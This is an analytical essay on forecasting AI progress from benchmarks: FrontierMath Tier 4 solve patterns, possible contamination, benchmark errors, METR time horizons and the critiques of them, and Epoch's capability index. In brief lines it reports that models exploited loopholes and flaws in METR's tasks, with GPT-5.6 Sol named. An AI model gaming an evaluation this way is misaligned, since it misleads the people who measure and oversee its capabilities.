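Kazdan and colleagues criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to such data on logarithmic scales. The points come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and the pattern at small *k* may not hold at large *k*. They instead estimate the distribution of success rates from the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They also make more attempts at the problems with the fewest successes, since another try at an easy problem adds almost no information. Their predictions were closer than those of the older methods to results from 10,000 attempts per problem. But they too use a Beta distribution, so their method would need an extra term for problems that no model can get right, such as the many in FrontierMath that turned out to have a wrong official answer.

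### Previously solved and never-solved problems on Tier 4

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* offered an early test of Burnham's argument. GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 private problems in two runs, one in the ChatGPT web app and one in Epoch AI's own harness, and solved six each time. It solved only four problems in both runs, so it solved eight in total. As of autumn 2025, models had solved nine of the 48 at least once.

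The total had risen to 13 by the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 11 of those 13 and four of the other 35, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The test took place around 23 January 2026, the date that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives for corrections to two problems that came up during the test.

In March, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems, or 38%, including one that no model had solved before. Epoch AI also ran the standard GPT-5.4 ten times, and one run solved another previously unsolved problem, which brought the total ever solved to 20. Models had therefore solved 18 problems before GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of them.

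| Model | Problems solved before by some model | Problems never solved before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 of 13 (85%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 17 of 18 (94%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

These figures support Burnham's argument well. The next strong model was far more likely to solve a problem in a single run if any model had already solved it once. Epoch AI's counting method somewhat favored GPT-5.2 Pro, because at least some of the 13 earlier solutions came from other versions of GPT-5.2 rather than from a previous generation of models.

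The time between a problem's first solution and reliable solutions also looks short. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to solve four of the problems in January, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved at least three of those four in its one run about two months later. GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts, which suggests a high average success rate across the set, though not necessarily on each problem.

New problems contributed at least as much to the progress as better reliability did. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, the record was 19%, or nine problems, all of them among the 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved six more, two from the previously solved group and four new ones, so two thirds of the improvement came from new problems. GPT-5.4 Pro then added two more from the previously solved group and one new one. These numbers are small, and the earlier record may have been a little low because Gemini 3 Pro, which held it, failed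 three problems through technical errors. Still, new problems can account for much of a gain even when models rarely solve them, because so many are left.

More attempts can partly substitute for a stronger model. The standard GPT-5.4 also reached 38% when Epoch AI counted every problem it solved in at least one of ten runs.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, owns the original 300 problems, and has seen most of the solutions. Epoch AI did not make this clear to many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that it could not disclose the funding without OpenAI's permission under their contract, and that it received permission only around the announcement of o3 in December 2024. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI admitted that it should have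 insisted on being open with contributors, and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, but they can compare results on problems OpenAI has seen with results on problems it hasn't. For the original version of Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 private questions but only 237 of the solutions. For Tier 4 it had 28 questions with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 entirely.

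| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models scored higher on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what leaked solutions would produce. But the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the others. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, a true advantage of 20 points would also fit the data. A better test would be whether models from other companies show the same differences between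 the two groups.

Developers did not need access to the problems for their models to score well. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on all the tiers, although OpenAI has exclusive access.

### Errors in four problems out of ten

Fable 5 set its records on a new version of the benchmark. According to 量子位, OpenAI had found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, and Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspect problems before mathematicians checked them one by one. According to a notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of these flags were probably right.

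The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI fixed 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and fixed 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 42% of all the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical and reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

Some models had therefore been right when the benchmark marked them wrong. One of the public sample problems contained a mistake, and several models had been answering it correctly as written. On Tier 4, a faulty grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 on one problem.

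The errors also change the meaning of the October 2025 experiment. Burnham had allowed for mistakes in 10% of the problems. If a third of the 290 problems, or about 97, had fatal errors and no model could match a wrong official answer, all 97 would have been among the 125 that no run had solved. The models together would then have solved 165 of the 193 sound problems, or 85%. The check with 100 extra attempts would also have been almost useless, because about eight of its ten problems would have been impossible to get right.

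This is probably too extreme, since a model can sometimes work out the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. But GPT-5's curve must have flattened partly because the benchmark was running out of problems that anyone could get right, not only because GPT-5 had reached the limit of its ability.

### From 20% to every problem solved

Epoch AI has retested some older models on the corrected version, so the Tier 4 scores can be followed continuously. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI, and the one for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two earliest figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, where the October 2025 model is evidently GPT-5 Pro.

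| Model | Release | Score on corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% |

With 41 private problems left, each is worth 2.4 points, so Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about two problems. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be luck. Anthropic's models improved even faster than OpenAI's, from 5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 88% for Fable 5 less than seven months later.

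Astra missed one problem in its run but solved the one that no model had solved before. 量子位 reported on 12 September 2026 that models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, 14 months after the tier came out, when the top score was about 5%. Epoch AI had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that this time the model's solution was close to his own and didn't use the usual numerical shortcut. Epoch AI has since recorded a score of 100% in a single run, so the best model can now solve every Tier 4 problem in one run, which previously took the combined runs of all models.

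Corrections alone can't explain how models solved the last problems. After GPT-5.4 Pro's test in March, 28 of the private problems remained unsolved. Epoch AI changed or removed 19 Tier 4 problems in June, so at least nine of the 28 stayed unchanged, and models solved all of these within about six months.

### Reliability or new problems?

At the end of the October 2025 experiment, Burnham asked whether future gains would come from the 57% of problems that some model had already solved or from those no model had solved. If they all came from the 57%, models would only have become more reliable. Burnham would regard gains on the unsolved problems as a meaningful advance in capability.

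Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 in June 2026. Even if it solved every problem in the original 57%, at least 30 points of its score seem to have come from problems outside that group. The writer Benjamin Todd puts the best FrontierMath score by September at 94%, which would raise the minimum to 37 points.

The subtraction only works if the problems stayed the same, but Epoch AI changed or removed 128 problems in Tiers 1–3. In October 2025, 125 problems in those tiers were still unsolved by any model, and in principle all of them could have been faulty. The calculation therefore guarantees nine new solutions on Tier 4 but can't guarantee any on Tiers 1–3.

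A fair calculation would require knowing how many of the corrected problems the October pool could have solved. GPT-5 Pro, which came out that month, apparently scores 56% on them in a single run, about the same as the combined score of all 127 runs on the original version. The pool would surely have done better than one run of one model. If it had solved 85% of the corrected problems, as in the extreme case above, the minimum contribution from new problems would fall from 37 points to nine. So new problems very likely contributed something, but 37 points is too high for a guaranteed minimum.

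Epoch AI could largely resolve this by running GPT-5 and the other models from the October pool many times on each of the corrected problems. That would show which problems these models could already solve in 2025, and how often.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench allow a cleaner comparison over a shorter period. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out the logic of a compiled program without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. Astra, released eight weeks later, solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

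If Astra had only become reliable at the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve within four attempts, it would have scored 68.7% in one attempt. At least 19.3 of the 32.1 points it gained must therefore have come from tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol may still have been able to solve some of these, since a model that solves a task 10% of the time will often fail it four times in a row. Giving it 32 attempts, as in the GPT-5 experiment, might have shown that more of Astra's gain came from greater reliability on tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve.

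## Converting task length into waiting time

Benchmark records show how long a problem went unsolved only after models have solved it, but METR's time horizon can be used to estimate the wait in advance. The method ranks tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them and tracks the length of task that the best models can complete. If that length keeps growing at a known rate, we can calculate when models will complete any given task from an estimate of how long it would take a person.

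### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

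METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of these tasks. Their attempts totaled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long.

The researchers then gave each model about eight attempts at every task. A program scored the results, and an attempt succeeded if it reached the standard set for people. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

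*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, a model succeeds on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks, 20% at four-hour tasks and 11% at eight-hour tasks.

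Finally, they plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon would typically finish a two-hour task in well under two hours. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share the work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

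### From a doubling time to a wait

Suppose the best horizon today is *H* and it doubles every *D* months. After *T* months it will be *H* × 2^(*T*/*D*). It reaches a task of length *L* when these two are equal, which gives

*T* = *D* × log₂(*L*/*H*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and *D* is the time each one takes. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, so an eight-hour task was three doublings away. At seven months per doubling, the wait should have been 21 months, ending in December 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which shortens the wait to 11 months.

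Models actually passed eight-hour tasks in February 2026. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, lists METR's first estimates for that winter's leading models: 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2, 6.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 14.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, and Lee later gave 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is still above eight. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, a little over 11 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

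The predicted wait depends heavily on which models and tasks go into the trend.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Predicted wait for an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Models from 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 20 months |
| 143 days | Models from 2024, original tasks | 14 months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, tasks revised in January 2026 | 13 months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, tasks revised in January 2026 | 9 months |
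| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 11 months |

The last row comes closest, but METR calculated that doubling time after the event, so it isn't a successful forecast. A forecaster in early 2025 would have had only the first two rows. Even the fastest rate within the 207-day trend's confidence interval gives a wait of 16 months. The interval allows for chance in the choice of tasks and in the models' attempts, but not for a change in pace.

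Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 lay well above the long-run trend and that progress might have been faster since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. A 135-day doubling time would have predicted a wait of 13 months, which is off by about two months.

The date of the eight-hour crossing is uncertain. Lee gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so its true horizon could have been below eight hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, so the crossing may have come with that model in November 2025, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

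### The wait after a failure

The formula gives the time until the best model has a 50% chance of completing a typical task of length *L*. But a task that a model has just failed is probably harder than is typical for its length. Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty for the same model. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

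A simplified model gives a rough correction. Suppose that a model either can or can't do a given task, that later models can do everything earlier ones could, and that β is 1 for all of them. A model with horizon *H* then fails a share *L*/(*H* + *L*) of the tasks of length *L*. Half of those failed tasks will have been solved when the share has halved, which happens when the best horizon reaches 2*H* + *L*. The median wait after a failure is therefore

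*D* × log₂(2 + *L*/*H*)

For a starting horizon of one hour, the two formulas give these waits:

| Task length | Typical task, *D* = 7 months | Failed task, *D* = 7 months | Typical task, *D* = 3.6 months | Failed task, *D* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | none | 8 months | none | 4 months |
| 1 hour | none | 11 months | none | 6 months |
| 8 hours | 21 months | 23 months | 11 months | 12 months |
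| 32 hours | 35 months | 36 months | 18 months | 18 months |

The correction matters a great deal for short tasks but hardly at all for long ones, which nearly all models fail at first. However short the task, the median wait after a real failure is at least one doubling, because something about that task is unusually hard for models. If a model with a horizon of many hours fails a ten-minute job, the next release may not fix it.

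Real waits will often be shorter than this because some failures are bad luck. The correction therefore applies best to tasks that a model has failed many times.

### From half the attempts to four in five

The same reasoning gives a reliability lag. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, it has an even chance on typical one-hour tasks. They become reliable, in the sense of an 80% success rate, when some later model's 80% horizon reaches one hour. If the ratio between the two horizons stays constant, that takes

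*D* × log₂(*h*₅₀/*h*₈₀)

METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80% success. The 50% horizon is about four times as long, so the 80% horizon lags it by two doublings. That lag is 14 months if horizons double every seven months, or about seven months if they double every 3.6 months.

The actual lag between a 50% and an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks was roughly between nine months and just over 11. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes in November 2025, about the same as for older models. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 63 minutes.

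That is longer than the seven months predicted at the faster doubling time, because the ratio between the two horizons changed. Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%. But in 2025, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, doubling about every four months, while the 80% horizon did not quite double in nine months. Readers discussing *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the faster trend, asked why the two no longer grew at the same rate.

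The next table uses METR's early estimates for each model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects the estimates for o3 and GPT-5. For Claude Mythos Preview, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports roughly 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives four hours at 80%.

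| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | Reliability lag at *D* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 7 months |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 8 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 | 14 months |
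| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | 0.25 | 7 months |

The ratio fell for a year and then apparently returned to where it started. Part of that may come from METR's mistake with regularisation, a setting that can make a fitted curve too flat, which exaggerates the distance between the two horizons. METR had corrected the mistake by the time it measured Mythos Preview. But 16 hours is at the upper limit of what METR considered measurable with those tasks, so the last row may not be accurate either.

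### A constant chance of going wrong

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why models do worse on longer tasks. Suppose that every minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of a mistake from which the model can't recover. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A task as long as the 50% horizon, *h*, has a 50% chance of success, and one twice as long has a 25% chance. For an 80% chance, the task's length must be *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32*h*. The 80% horizon would therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every AI model, however capable. The reliability lag would always be 1.6 doublings, which is 11 months if horizons double every seven months and six months if they double every 3.6 months.

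All six ratios in the table are below 0.32, and two are less than a third of that. Success declines more gradually with task length than Ord's formula implies, so models fail more of the short tasks and solve more of the long ones.

The risk could still be constant within each task. Tasks of the same length can carry different risks, and mixing them flattens the curve. Suppose a model has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon about ten minutes, a ratio of 0.22, the same as for o3. GPT-5 solved many tasks either every time or never, which suggests that such differences in risk are large. Alternatively, the risk may fall as a task goes on, for example because a model that has set up the work correctly has passed the part where it was most likely to fail. The two horizons alone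 aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The shape of the curve matters most for tasks much longer than the model's horizon. For a model with a one-hour horizon, Ord's formula gives a 0.4% chance of success on an eight-hour task, while the logistic curve with a β of 1 gives 11%. Someone paying for repeated attempts would therefore expect the first success much sooner under the logistic curve.

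The wait for high reliability is even harder to predict. Under Ord's formula, the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so going from 50% to 99% takes six doublings, or 22 months at the faster rate. A logistic curve with a β of 1 gives 24 months, but the flatter one that METR first fitted to Opus 4.6 gives almost four years. These are all extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

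### New tasks, new trends

As models improved, METR began to run out of tasks that they failed. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit.

The change raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Each new figure lies within or close to the old confidence interval, but together they make the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The models themselves had not changed, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

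METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the revised set as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited made measurement even harder in June.

For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues used new and harder tasks, some far longer than any in the earlier sets. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. This figure and the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 come from different tasks, and the January revision shows how much that can matter. Comparing the two directly would suggest that horizons had only a little more than doubled in nine months, much slower than one doubling every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

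The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the November rate. A forecaster who starts from that horizon alone could therefore be wrong by many months, even with the right assumptions about future progress. The trend is more certain than its individual points because, as Kwa and colleagues explain, tasks that happen to be easy for models raise all their horizons together and leave the slope much the same.

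The formula also assumes that every doubling of the time horizon is equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this by letting the relation between human time and difficulty for models take any smooth shape. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, it found that difficulty hardly increases between two and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, but the formula gives the same wait for both because both are tenfold increases.

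This makes the recent progress look more impressive. In METR's revised figures, the best horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 5.7 months, and much of that rise was in the easy stretch. It then doubled every 3.7 months on the harder stretch, reaching 320 minutes with Opus 4.5. If Fithian is right, growth in models' underlying ability sped up more than growth in their horizons did.

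### Witkin's objections

Forecasters rely heavily on these measurements. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast AI 2027, has called METR's tasks the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the measurements can't support such forecasts, because the tasks are artificial, the people timed on them were too few and unrepresentative, and many of the human times are estimates.

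If one of these faults makes every horizon too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but the true wait is longer than predicted by a fixed amount. A tenfold error adds 3.3 doublings, which is 12 months at the 3.6-month rate and 23 at the seven-month rate. If the error grows or shrinks as tasks get longer, the doubling time is wrong, and predictions get worse the further ahead they extend.

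METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, since they come with complete instructions and a program can score the results. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length. But performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate and showed no sign of levelling off, which suggests that messiness adds a fixed delay more than it slows the trend. The researchers allow that progress could still be slower across the full range of software engineering work, since a program can score even the messier tasks.

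Automatic scoring also misses some failures. METR later found that models performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it against set criteria. Naam argues from AI companies' own records that the gap between METR's horizons and real research work is large and growing.

Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 attempts by testers at the longer tasks, of which only 286 succeeded. Most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they weren't typical programmers. They were also new to the code they worked on. METR gave some of its own software problems to both contractors and the people who maintained the software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' results matched what one would expect from the contractors' times.

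METR answers that a horizon describes work by someone without prior knowledge of the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. This answers the objection only if users convert their own tasks to that scale. A job that takes an experienced maintainer an hour may count as five to 18 hours on METR's scale. A one-hour horizon would then have to double 2.3 to 4.2 times to reach it, which would take eight to 15 months at the faster rate, although the maintainer might think that a model with that horizon could already do the job.

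*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons while treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which moves a predicted date by about four months at the faster rate. Accounting for testers' failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that some testers failed are harder than the successful times suggest. None of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

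Witkin's complaint about estimated times has become more serious since the original paper, when METR used estimates for 21 of its tasks. The tasks of eight hours or more determine the newest models' horizons, and by January 2026 people had completed timed runs on only five of those 31 tasks. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times, the newest horizons would be too long while the older ones stayed correct. An apparent rise from one hour to eight in 11 months would then be a rise from one hour to four, and the doubling time would be 5.5 months instead of 3.7.

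The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and make progress look slower than it is. The published data aren't enough to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the rest.

More measurements would settle the matter, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time the testers finished, models might be able to solve those tasks too.

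### Other kinds of work

A wait calculated from METR's main trend applies to software tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In a field where horizons are a hundred times shorter but grow equally fast, models are 6.6 doublings behind, which is about two years at 3.6 months per doubling.

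The doubling time varies too. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, half as long as on their own tasks with models from the same period. They suspect the human times explain the difference, because those times represent maintainers who know the code well and may be too short for the easier problems. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes when it must answer without writing out any reasoning, and that such horizons have doubled only about once a year since 2019. At that rate, models would need more than seven years to reach eight-hour tasks without written reasoning. Much of the fast growth in the main trend must therefore come from models' ability to reason at length and use tools.

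Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Progress may have sped up less where answers are hard to check.

METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

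METR reports that models are improving on work that is hard to score. But the formula needs a current horizon, and there isn't one for a task on which no model has yet produced a useful result. For example, a good evaluation takes a researcher two weeks to design, which gives the task length *L* but not the horizon *H*. The 27-hour horizon is for checkable tasks, so it can't predict when a model will design a good evaluation.

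## Comparing models on one scale

METR has to time people on long tasks, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI's capability index instead uses existing benchmark scores, and a computer can fit it in a few seconds. However, no model has been run on every benchmark. An old model would score zero on FrontierMath, and a new one would score nearly 100% on a reading test from 2018, so few people would run either. Ho and colleagues placed models and benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark.

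### How the index joins benchmarks

The method gives each model a single number for its ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models far below that level score close to 0% and models far above it score close to 100%, so a benchmark is only useful for comparing models between these extremes. This middle range is narrow when the tasks are all about equally hard, which makes the slope steep, and wider when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which makes the slope shallow.

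Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They then chose the other values to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

In an invented example, model A has taken an easy benchmark and a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard one.

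| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Hard benchmark (slope 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 83% | 10% |
| Model B | not tested | 88% |

A's score of 83% on the easy benchmark means α(*C* − *D*) is ln(0.83/0.17), or about 1.6. This benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so A's ability is also 1.6. On the hard benchmark, A's score of 10% corresponds to −2.2. Dividing by the slope of 4 puts A's ability 0.55 below the benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2.15. B's score of 88% corresponds to 2.0, so B's ability is 0.5 above the difficulty, or 2.65. The formula predicts that B would score about 93% on the easy benchmark, on which it was not tested.

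The two models differ by 1.05 units on both tests, but that difference produces a gap of ten percentage points on the easy test and 78 on the hard one. A's two scores connect the benchmarks. If A had taken only the easy test, the difficulty of the hard one would be undetermined, and B could be anywhere on the scale. The slope of 4 also has to be estimated, in practice from other models' scores. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

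The abilities in the example are close to the paper's estimates for GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date version of the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it rescales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Among models that set a record when they came out, ability rose by an average of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). By the paper's conversion, that corresponds to time horizons doubling about every four months.

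### How long a model stays in the lead

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI found that no later model has led for nearly as long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

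How long a model leads depends on the size of its lead and how fast rivals close it, so it is not a reliable measure of how much faster AI now improves. GPT-4 had an unusually large lead. Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released four months later, has an estimated ability of 1.40, against GPT-4's 1.60. Claude 3 Opus reached 1.67 about eight months after that. Anthropic was therefore gaining about 0.4 units a year, not much less than the long-run average for record-setting models, but it still needed most of a year to pass GPT-4, and the record hardly moved in that time.

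Suppose the best models improve at a steady 0.55 units a year. If one company releases one model a year, each model leads for a year. If six companies on the same trend each release one model a year, two months apart, each model leads for only two months, and by only 0.09 units, even though progress is no faster. The same happens if one company releases six models a year, because a model also loses the lead when its own developer replaces it.

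The drop from a year to seven weeks is 7.4-fold. If the pace of progress had doubled in the meantime, that would explain a factor of two, and smaller leads and more frequent releases would have to explain the remaining factor of 3.7. This division is rough because it compares one exceptional model with the median of all the later ones, but it fits The Decoder's observation that the steps between successive leaders have become smaller as well as faster.

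Some changes in the lead may not be real. In December 2025, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, equal to 4.4 months of progress at the average pace. When models are this close, a few lucky scores or a different choice of benchmarks can decide which comes first.

### How long rivals take to catch up

The current four-month lag of the best open-weight models comes from this index. At the average pace of progress, four months amounts to 0.18 units. If the frontier has sped up, four months is now a larger gap in ability, so the open models could be further behind than before even if the lag has stayed the same.

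Followers can keep up with less computing power partly because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's level a year later, if it knew the same methods. The estimate is very uncertain, because results for different families of models ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold one.

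Models small enough for a home computer take longer to match the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model that could run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. That estimate is now more than a year old, and it may have been too favourable even then, because developers can tune small models to do well on familiar benchmarks, and a small model has less room for knowledge that no benchmark covers.

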